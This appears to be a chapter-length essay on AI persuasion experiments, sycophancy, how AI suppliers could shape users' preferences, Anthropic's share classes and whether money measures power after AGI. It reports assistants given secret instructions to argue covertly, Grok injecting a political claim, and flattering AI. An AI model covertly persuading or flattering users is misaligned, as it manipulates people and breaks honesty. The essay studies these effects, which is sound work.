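A company that writes an AI assistant's instructions can decide how the assistant describes a political dispute, and could make it take sides. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatment, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A more careful company might have its assistant argue less conspicuously and, over the years, change what people want as well as what they believe. Two large 2026 studies tested how well AI persuades people, and their results seem at first to conflict.

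### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after spending about 15 minutes exchanging messages with a human or an AI. Nobody told them which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

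Relative to that group, ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and preparing for about eight hours, while the AI systems moved them by about 13. After the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place, they moved opinions by only 9.7 points.

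The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

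In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the comparison group. The AI increased it by 21 pence.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of use, they began the test by randomly assigning 3,160 of the voters to three groups.

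For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant. At the end, one of the ordinary-assistant groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while the other two groups chatted about autumn.

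Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, a change that could easily be chance. The one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale made from three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), which was barely statistically significant, while the open conversation's effect was 0.36.

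Covert argument did badly partly because it had few openings. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. When it came up, the assistant typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because people whose usual topics offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, and their opinions moved no further.

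### Opinions and lasting wants

An opinion about a policy can change while the wants behind it stay the same. Someone who cares about poverty may support a basic income after reading that it works and oppose it after reading that it doesn't. Neither study directly measured deeper wants, such as how much people value money, leisure or family.

Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to testing whether a change lasts. They questioned participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Those who had chatted about the charity got another £1 about four and a half months later, and the AI no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The donations show that AI can change what people do with a small windfall soon after a chat, but not that it makes them more generous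 in the long run.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues more closely resembles how an assistant might shape tastes over months of ordinary use. However, it covered only one policy, which they chose because few people have firm views on it. The difference between 1 and 21 points also depends on timing, since they measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some of the covert arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. If the 21-point effect faded as much as the one in the British experiments, only about 3 points would remain.

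### Adults in the position of children

Song's model of land, like most economic models, takes people's wants as given, so the weight β they put on the fixed good never changes. If a company persuaded everyone to care more about land, raising β from 1 to 1.2, the price in the earlier example would rise from 9 to 10.8 with no change in the amount of land. Some economists study particular wants, such as the wish for exclusive goods, but forecasters of an automated economy rarely ask who might change those wants.

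Jan Kulveit argued in February 2026 that this omission matters much more once AI systems are far more capable than people. Kulveit compares adults in that world to a five-year-old. The child has real preferences, but parents can usually change them, often just by pointing out consequences or arranging a new experience. Children of religious parents, for example, will probably believe in God. Young children also know so little about the world that any adult could cheat them, which is one reason the law protects them from some kinds of influence. Adults dealing with much more capable systems might likewise adopt ideas those systems produced, and come to want things that mainly benefit somebody else.

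The comparison has limits. AI systems in 2026 could already produce facts much faster than the people they were talking to, yet most of their effect was gone within months. But no experiment has given an AI years of daily contact with someone, as parents have with a child.

Kulveit suggests that adults may need legal protection for their minds, and that economists could then no longer assume people should be left to choose for themselves. That inference may go too far, since many countries restrict addictive products and remain broadly liberal. Kulveit's criticism might not affect forecasts of output or labour's share of income. It is a more serious problem for the conclusion that people are better off because they get more of what they want.

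### How preferences pass from parents and society

Economists do have a model of how parents shape tastes. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, consider a population with two traits, which could be thrift and free spending. Parents care about their children but judge the children's choices by their own tastes, so they want to pass on their own trait. They succeed with probability τ. Otherwise the child copies someone picked at random from society. If a fraction q of people are thrifty, the chance that a thrifty family's child turns out thrifty is

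P = τ + (1 − τ)q

When 20% of people are thrifty and thrifty parents succeed 40% of the time, this is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 52%.

Thrifty parents among spenders have to try hard, because a child left to society would probably become a spender. Spenders hardly need to bother. In the simple version given in Bisin and Verdier's *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (2023), a thrifty parent's effort is

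τ = (1 − q)ΔV

where ΔV is how much the parent would mind having a child with the other trait. Suppose ΔV is 0.5 for both groups. With 20% of people thrifty, thrifty parents succeed 40% of the time and spenders 10%, so the thrifty share rises to about 25% in the next generation. It eventually settles at 50%. Minority tastes survive in this model because the families who hold them work harder to pass them on.

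That result depends on children copying people at random. Suppose instead that one AI adviser, which always encourages spending, supplies a fifth of the influence on children outside the family. If parents adjust their efforts as before, the thrifty share settles at about 33%. If the adviser supplies half of the outside influence or more, thrift dies out. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a minority preference that can survive a hostile majority can still disappear when everyone listens to the same opposing source.

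Such a source can also change a culture quickly. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016), a paper on cultural evolution, describes models in which new traits spread faster when one person passes them to many. Unlike a random neighbour, a supplier can also plan which traits to spread. Bisin and Verdier's survey covers models of "cultural leaders", who may gain by making their followers less tolerant of outsiders even when the followers are worse off. In one model, leaders can gradually radicalise a community unless they have to compete with one another.

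### Attention, trust and the first adviser

AI makes skilled argument easy to produce, but people still have limited attention, and they give little of it to politics. In late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections, about one in 200 American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

A company can create some opportunities to raise a subject with its users. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen. Three weeks later, the share had risen to 60%. Whoever designs the home screen therefore has an advantage that someone who argues better but has no home screen cannot easily match.

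Trust is also limited, and persuasion can use it up. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than others to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their general trust in it did not measurably fall, so the penalty was small, but the assistant also changed their opinions only slightly.

Early influence is scarcer still, because only one adviser can be the first. Parents have this position with a young child, and an assistant that comes with a phone, or that a school chooses for its pupils, could have a similar one. People would already have formed habits and opinions with its help before they tried a rival.

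### A few suppliers with very many users

A few AI assistants already reach a large part of humanity, and more people than any newspaper does. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in February 2026, according to PPC Land, and Gizmodo reports that Google's Gemini has reached a billion monthly users. These figures don't show that Gemini is ahead, because its count includes people who open it only once a month.

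But users do switch chatbots. Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini's share of the chatbot app market rose from 14.7% to 25.2% in about a year, and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%, while ChatGPT's share fell. This competition limits what any one supplier can do, but each can still decide which positions its AI will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers have this power even if both sides of a dispute can use the best AI.

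An assistant's memory of its user might make people less willing to switch to another assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots had access to the earlier conversations, some had a summary of the user's survey answers, and the rest had no information about the user. How useful people found the AI and how close they felt to it changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. Personalisation did affect how they shared information and sought advice.

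Five days is too short to show what years of memory would do. Users may also be able to move their history to a new assistant. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used another assistant to have it write a handover document for the new one.

### Do people become more alike?

Having several suppliers protects variety only if their models differ. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models from three companies revise 86 essays that students wrote in 2021 about self-driving cars. The models all pushed the essays in the same direction, whereas the students' own revisions had changed them in many different directions. The models also changed the essays' meaning, even when told to correct only the grammar.

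In a second experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy users of AI were much more likely to take no side, and the number of neutral essays rose by nearly 70%. But participants chose how much to use the AI, and people without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from AI made people's stories better but also more similar to one another. AI may be making speech more similar too. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) found that people had started using a chatbot's favourite words in spontaneous conversation. The change was detectable because a single model, GPT-3.5, dominated for about 18 months. Borrowing a word is very different from acquiring a new want, but it does show that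 people absorb something from these systems without being asked to.

Some of the growing similarity is older than chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) measured how well software could identify scientists' native languages from their English papers. Accuracy fell over time, but mostly before large language models, around when machine translation improved. The later decline was not statistically significant.

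People can also become more alike because they have learned something. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted an AI. The AI was sycophantic. It flattered users, tended to agree with them, and offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who consulted the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no advice. The advice also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. So convergence by itself is weak evidence of manipulation.

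### Rival advisers and resistance

Hearing other people's views offers some protection against AI persuasion. In simulations from *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral AI influenced mixed groups less than like-minded ones, possibly because people in mixed groups were already hearing different opinions. Real groups may behave differently, but the result fits Bisin and Verdier's model, in which a child who meets many kinds of people can pick up many kinds of taste.

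People also resist persuasion when they notice it, but they may be slower to notice it from a chatbot. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that offer more than one point of view, cites evidence that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and so resist them less. Velez and colleagues also chose restrained instructions. A company could train a model to persuade, as it trains in other rules, and might get a larger effect. That training would still leave evidence in the model's answers, so outside auditors could ask it the same questions every month and look for changes.

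Flattery is harder to guard against because people like it, up to a point. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a flattering AI more than a non-flattering one and were more likely to return to it, even though it made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed an ordinary assistant less when it became even more sycophantic. The two results are compatible if users want some flattery and existing models already provide about enough. Competition would then discourage companies from adding more flattery, but would not push them to remove what is already there.

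### When satisfaction stops being evidence

Companies and economists usually judge a service by whether people like it, pay for it and come back. Those measures can mislead when the service also affects what people like. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be weakening users' control over their own beliefs and choices, for example by writing personal messages that people then sent word for word. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their control.

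Suppose a woman wants to play Chopin and rates her AI piano teacher 5 out of 10 because she is making slow progress. The teacher could improve its lessons until she plays well and gives it an 8. Or it could gradually persuade her that simple tunes are all she ever wanted, and she might give it an 8 then too. The company would see the same rating and the same subscription in both cases.

Asking what she wanted a year earlier would reveal the difference, but not which outcome was better. Good teachers also change what their pupils want, and she may be happier with the simple tunes. A regulator who disagreed would, like the parents in Bisin and Verdier's model, be judging her choice by someone else's tastes. A trial could randomly assign different assistants to thousands of people and follow them for several years to see whether their wants drifted apart, but it could not show whose had changed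 for the better.

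## Whether money measures power

Wealth is often a good indicator of power, since a billionaire can buy land, hire lawyers and build a data centre. But judging power by wealth can be misleading. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic could not buy permission to turn its own models back on.

Money measures power over a thing if the thing is for sale, if its price reflects control as well as income, and if someone will enforce the buyer's claim. A flat in a peaceful city meets all three conditions. Anyone with enough money can buy it, the buyer collects the rent and chooses the tenants, and a court will remove a squatter. An honest judge's ruling fails the first condition because it is not for sale. A share without a vote fails the second because its buyer gets only income. A valid deed to a house in a town occupied by an enemy army may fail the third, and be worth nothing, because no one will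 enforce it.

### One share with most of the votes

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for the sale, sets out five classes of share, which separate income from control unusually clearly.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
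| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | The founders' company (a single share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | None | Elects most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | A few limited matters |

The general vote covers almost everything that shareholders decide. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, it elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They choose most of the board that oversees the company's managers, but do not run the company themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they hold the Class F share, and that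 with the employees' support they could overrule the trust.

Suppose an investor bought a tenth of the shares offered to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that the offering had come to 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, so a tenth would be 112.7 million shares, costing about $9.4 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts Amazon's 1.94 billion shares at 14.6% of the company. That implies about 13.3 billion shares in all, or 13.4 billion including the extra shares that the banks handling the sale had an option to buy. The investor would therefore own about 0.84% of Anthropic. If the company made $20 billion in profit and paid it all out, the investor would receive $168 million. Mowshowitz's heading for the filing's dividend policy is "There Will Be No Dividends", so for now any gain would have to come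 from a higher share price.

The investor's share of the vote depends on how many Class A shares exist. The seven founders own about 1.7 billion, and the public's shares bring the total to at least 2.8 billion. The total can't exceed about 9.7 billion, because Amazon's and Google's shares have no votes. The investor would therefore have between 0.6% and 2% of the general vote.

Even that overstates the investor's influence. If all holders of Class A shares voted together, they would lose 49.9% to 50.1%. According to the filing, these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Someone who bought all the public's shares for $93.5 billion would be in the same position.

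Class A shareholders' votes would count in two situations. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Class A shareholders would then control the general vote, though the trust would still elect most of the board. Someone who buys Class A shares in 2026 therefore gets a small chance of some control later.

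Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that the founders could give away 98% and keep their say over the Class F share. Each would then have about $400 million left. Amazon's stake is worth about 400 times that amount but carries no vote.

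Investors seem to have paid nothing extra for the vote that comes with Class A shares. On the day Anthropic sold Class A shares to the public at $83, it sold Class N shares to seven technology companies at the same price. This is weaker evidence than it appears to be, because Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, and the seven companies mostly supply the AI industry, so they may have had other reasons to invest. But the price does fit the rest of the arrangement, in which a Class A vote is worth very little.

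Amazon and Google have influence over Anthropic that does not come from their shares. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121 billion with Google over the next several years. Cloud marketplaces, including theirs, brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its cloud suppliers may put their own computing needs first. Zinner adds that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, such as rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing. Zinner cautions that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company. Even so, Amazon probably has more influence over Anthropic than the investor with $9.4 billion of voting shares.

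Such arrangements are becoming common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. The usual defence is that founders can pursue long-term goals without giving in to investors who want quick profits. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts this but notes that the arrangement leaves decisions about safety and access with a small group. A list of Anthropic's largest investors would therefore be a poor guide to who runs it.

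### Five ways to pay everyone the same

Plans for sharing the income from machines can separate money from control in the same way. Trammell and Ho's comparison for Epoch AI, published in June 2026, ranks five of them by how much control they give people over the machines. Philanthropy by the machines' owners gives the least, followed by a universal basic income paid from taxes, a sovereign wealth fund that owns shares for the public, and personal shares for every citizen. Personal shares with a "kill switch", which lets each citizen direct, shut down or destroy some of the machines, give the most.

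In a hypothetical country of a million people whose machines earn $20 billion a year, any of these plans could pay out half the earnings, or $10,000 per person. The plans differ in what happens when someone wants the payments to stop.

If the owners no longer want to give, philanthropy ends at once, while a basic income continues because the law makes them pay. If the machine companies move abroad, the government may lose the taxes that fund the basic income, but a state fund still owns half the companies and receives its dividends. A new government that wants the money for something else can keep the fund's dividends, but it would find it harder to take dividends that go straight to a million shareholders. If it stopped recognising their shares altogether, only people with kill switches could do anything about it without outside help.

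Trammell and Ho accept that control has more than one dimension, so their ranking is only approximate. A state fund with half the votes could replace a company's directors at the next meeting, while a citizen with one two-millionth of the votes would have to organise hundreds of thousands of others to do the same. Personal shares might also come without votes. If a government gave everyone Class A shares in Anthropic, people would have an income from the company wherever it moved, but hardly any say in what it did.

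The founders' pledge belongs at the bottom of this scale because they would give away most of their income from Anthropic but keep their control over it. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million nonvoting Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund.

A government could pay people cash and let them buy whatever they wanted, rather than provide control directly. The case for cash is that people want different things. One person might buy voting shares, another might prefer a small farm to run themselves, and a third might spend everything, trusting the government to keep paying. Trammell and Ho compare the choice to the debate over giving poor people money or food stamps.

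They give three reasons why a government might still provide control directly. People used to living on wages may save too little of their basic income or invest it badly. The state may be able to do the job more cheaply, since a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers cannot reach, and can vote its shares without organising millions of people. And when a few people control most of the machines, they may gain political power over everyone else, including those who managed their own money sensibly.

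The argument about political power seems the strongest, because it applies even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a voting share costs $102 and a non-voting share with the same dividend costs $100. One citizen's vote will almost never change a decision, so each citizen is better off buying the non-voting share and keeping the $2. If they all do this, anyone willing to pay the extra 2% can collect the votes, and the citizens lose control of the companies whose dividends they live on. Handing out voting shares would solve this only if the government also banned their sale, which would take away some of the freedom that makes cash attractive.

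Kill switches would give people power that did not depend on a court, but they would be dangerous. If each of a million people could shut down part of the electricity grid, a single blackmailer, or a hacker who broke into the devices, could do a lot of harm. Trammell and Ho mention the idea mainly to show how far control could go. A switch that worked only when, say, a tenth of the owners pressed it would be safer. But the owners would then have to organise, and a government that wanted to keep the machines running would try to stop them.

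### When roubles were not enough

The Soviet Union had money, prices and shops, yet money often did not decide who got what. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), the Hungarian economist János Kornai explained why goods were so scarce. When a state factory lost money, the government usually rescued it, which Kornai called a soft budget constraint. Managers therefore had little reason to economise on steel and good reason to hoard it in case the next delivery did not arrive. Because they hoarded it, shortages persisted even as the country produced more steel.

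The state also kept many consumer prices so low that demand exceeded supply. Suppose a town received 20 cars at 5,000 roubles each, and 100 families had saved that much. In a market, the price would rise until 80 of them dropped out. At a fixed price, somebody had to choose the 20 families or decide the order of the queue, and that person's salary did not reflect this power.

People responded with *blat*, the use of personal contacts to get scarce goods or get round official procedures. A Russian proverb advises people to have a hundred friends rather than a hundred roubles. The sociologist Alena Ledeneva described blat in *Russia's Economy of Favours* (1998), drawing on interviews with people who had lived this way. A butcher might put aside good meat for a doctor, who might later find a hospital bed for the butcher's mother. The meat and the bed belonged to the state, so the butcher and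 the doctor were exchanging access to them. Ledeneva distinguishes blat from bribery because the favours usually passed between people who knew each other and thought of themselves as helping friends.

In the Soviet Union, people could use roubles to buy food legally at farmers' markets, where prices were higher than in state shops, and to buy much else on the black market. But two families with the same savings could live very differently if one of them knew the butcher. High officials could also use special shops that were closed to other people, however much money they had.

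The end of the system was even harder on people who had relied on money. In January 1992 the Russian government freed most prices, and consumer prices rose about 26-fold over that year. By the end of it, 5,000 roubles in savings, ignoring interest, could buy only what about 190 roubles had bought at the start. Factory managers had controlled state property without owning it, and when the government privatised it, they were often able to turn that control into wealth by acquiring shares cheaply. Contacts also remained useful, though Ledeneva found that people increasingly used them to get money through loans, contracts and jobs.

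The Soviet shortages show that money can circulate for decades while access to goods depends on something else. The government's approval of GPT-5.6's first customers, one by one, was another example, though smaller and shorter-lived. But the Soviet shortages came from rules about prices and bailouts, so they are not evidence that an automated economy would work this way.

### Could AI make money more powerful?

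Rudolf Laine, who expects inequality to freeze after AGI, thinks AI will greatly increase what money can buy. At present, a rich person who wants results has to find talented people. This is difficult because someone without expertise cannot easily tell who is good, outstanding people are rare, and many of them care more about their own vision than about a high salary. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and had billions of dollars to spend on it, but SpaceX became far more successful. Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane likewise lost to the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop.

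Critics dispute the rocket example because SpaceX also had money from investors and customers, but the general point doesn't depend on it. Talent is hard to buy because each talented person is unique and can say no. Once an AI system can do a star researcher's work, anyone who can pay for the chips can run one copy of it, or a thousand, without having to recruit them away from other projects.

If Laine is right, AI would add expertise to the things money can buy. This depends on developers selling their best systems to anyone who can pay. They might keep those systems for their own research, or a government might limit who could use them. A rich person could then be unable to buy access, just as the Soviet family could not get a car simply by saving up for one.

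Another reply to Laine is that when one thing becomes easy to buy, value moves to the next bottleneck. One side in a lawsuit might be able to afford a hundred excellent AI lawyers and the other ten thousand. The richer side can examine every document and test every argument, but the same judge still has to read the result. After a certain point, more lawyers add almost nothing because the judge's attention is the bottleneck.

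This reply is correct, but it does not settle whether money would lose its power. If the next bottleneck is land or electricity, rich people can buy that too. If it is the judgment of an honest court, they cannot buy it, but they would still have an advantage if the court heard only people who could pay an enormous fee.

The form in which people hold their wealth would also matter more. A person with a million dollars in the bank and a person with a million-dollar stake in a nuclear power station are equally wealthy today. The first depends on central banks to preserve the money's value, while the second owns part of something that AI systems need. If electricity became the main bottleneck, the second person would soon be much richer.

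### Whether savings would survive the change

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now writes forecasts about AI, doubts that saving money now to spend after AGI makes sense. This leaves open whether people would still use money. He gives several reasons for his doubt. The new economy might run on commands, with little role for prices. People might lose control of the AI systems or die in a war over them. Whoever controlled the systems might redistribute wealth, perhaps equally or perhaps according to who was on good terms with the leaders. Even if savings survived, they might be worth less to their owners because everyone would already live well.

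A saver can answer part of this. If everybody dies, neither savers nor spenders have anything left, so the risk is a reason to spend somewhat more now, but not to stop saving. A 30% chance of losing everything cuts the expected value of savings by 30%, which is a modest loss if they would otherwise grow a thousandfold. Kokotajlo's point about comfort is harder to answer. Most people care far more about having a good house instead of a cramped flat than they would about owning a whole planet instead of half of one. Exceptions include people who want to fund as much good work as possible, or who could use the money to live longer.

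A family's savings could also make it much richer without making it more powerful. The world's wealth is roughly $500 trillion, so a family with $1 million owns one part in 500 million of it. If everybody's wealth grew a thousandfold, the family would have $1 billion but the same share. It could buy a thousand times as many machine-made goods if their prices stayed the same. But richer families could still outbid it for a particular beach, and its donations to a politician would carry no more weight than before, because everyone else could also give a thousand times as much.

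Several of Kokotajlo's reasons concern enforcement, which Jan Kulveit regards as the weak point in economists' forecasts. Economic models usually take property for granted. In practice, a person owns a factory because police officers, judges and soldiers will act if someone seizes it. If machines took over their work, ownership of factories and shares would depend on whoever controlled the machines.

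There is a reasonable case that those with power would respect property. Large owners need one another's claims to hold, much as Trammell and Ho imagine rich taxpayers policing one another, and companies will not build data centres if anyone can take them. But these reasons protect small owners less well. If the large owners agreed to cancel every holding under $10 million, their own claims would be as safe as before. Law, habit, conscience or the fear that they might be next would have to restrain them.

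Enforcement matters for votes as much as for income. Anthropic is a Delaware company, so the founders' 50.1% depends on Delaware's courts and legislature.

### Capital as a measure of power

In *Capital as Power* (2009), the political economists Jonathan Nitzan and Shimshon Bichler argue that capital measures not machines or their productivity but the power of its owners to shape society in ways that bring them income. That power includes patents, favourable laws, control of suppliers and the ability to keep rivals out. Nitzan and Bichler would therefore object to treating money and power as separate things that may or may not go together.

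Nitzan and Bichler start from the way investors value a company. If investors expect it to earn $10 billion a year indefinitely and want a 5% return, they will pay $200 billion for it. If they fear that a government may shut down its main product, they may want a 10% return to make up for the risk, which would halve the company's value to $100 billion. So the price responds to threats to the owners' control. Nitzan and Bichler care most about relative values. In their view, a company whose value grows by 20% while the average company's grows by 50% has lost power, even though its owners are richer.

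This view explains some of the earlier cases well. The few companies that make most of the world's memory gained from a shortage that left other people with fewer phones, which is hard to explain with a theory that equates capital with useful output. The view is also a better guide than a person's income to who benefits from a bottleneck. Nitzan and Bichler's emphasis on relative wealth fits the case of the family whose savings grow a thousandfold while its share of the world stays the same.

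The theory has more difficulty accounting for power that earns nothing. The Class F and Class T shares have no claim on profits, so by the investors' method they are worth zero, yet together their holders can elect all of Anthropic's directors. The Commerce Department also has power but no share price. Nitzan and Bichler could reply that Anthropic's market value is meant to measure the power of the whole company, not to show who makes decisions within it. That is a fair reply, but it means market value can't be used to find out who is in charge.

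Some uses of power would lower Nitzan and Bichler's measure of it. Suppose Anthropic's seven founders decided that a new model was too dangerous to sell and gave up $10 billion of profit by holding it back. The company's market value would probably fall, and by this measure it would have become less powerful, even though its founders had kept a product from everyone else in the world.
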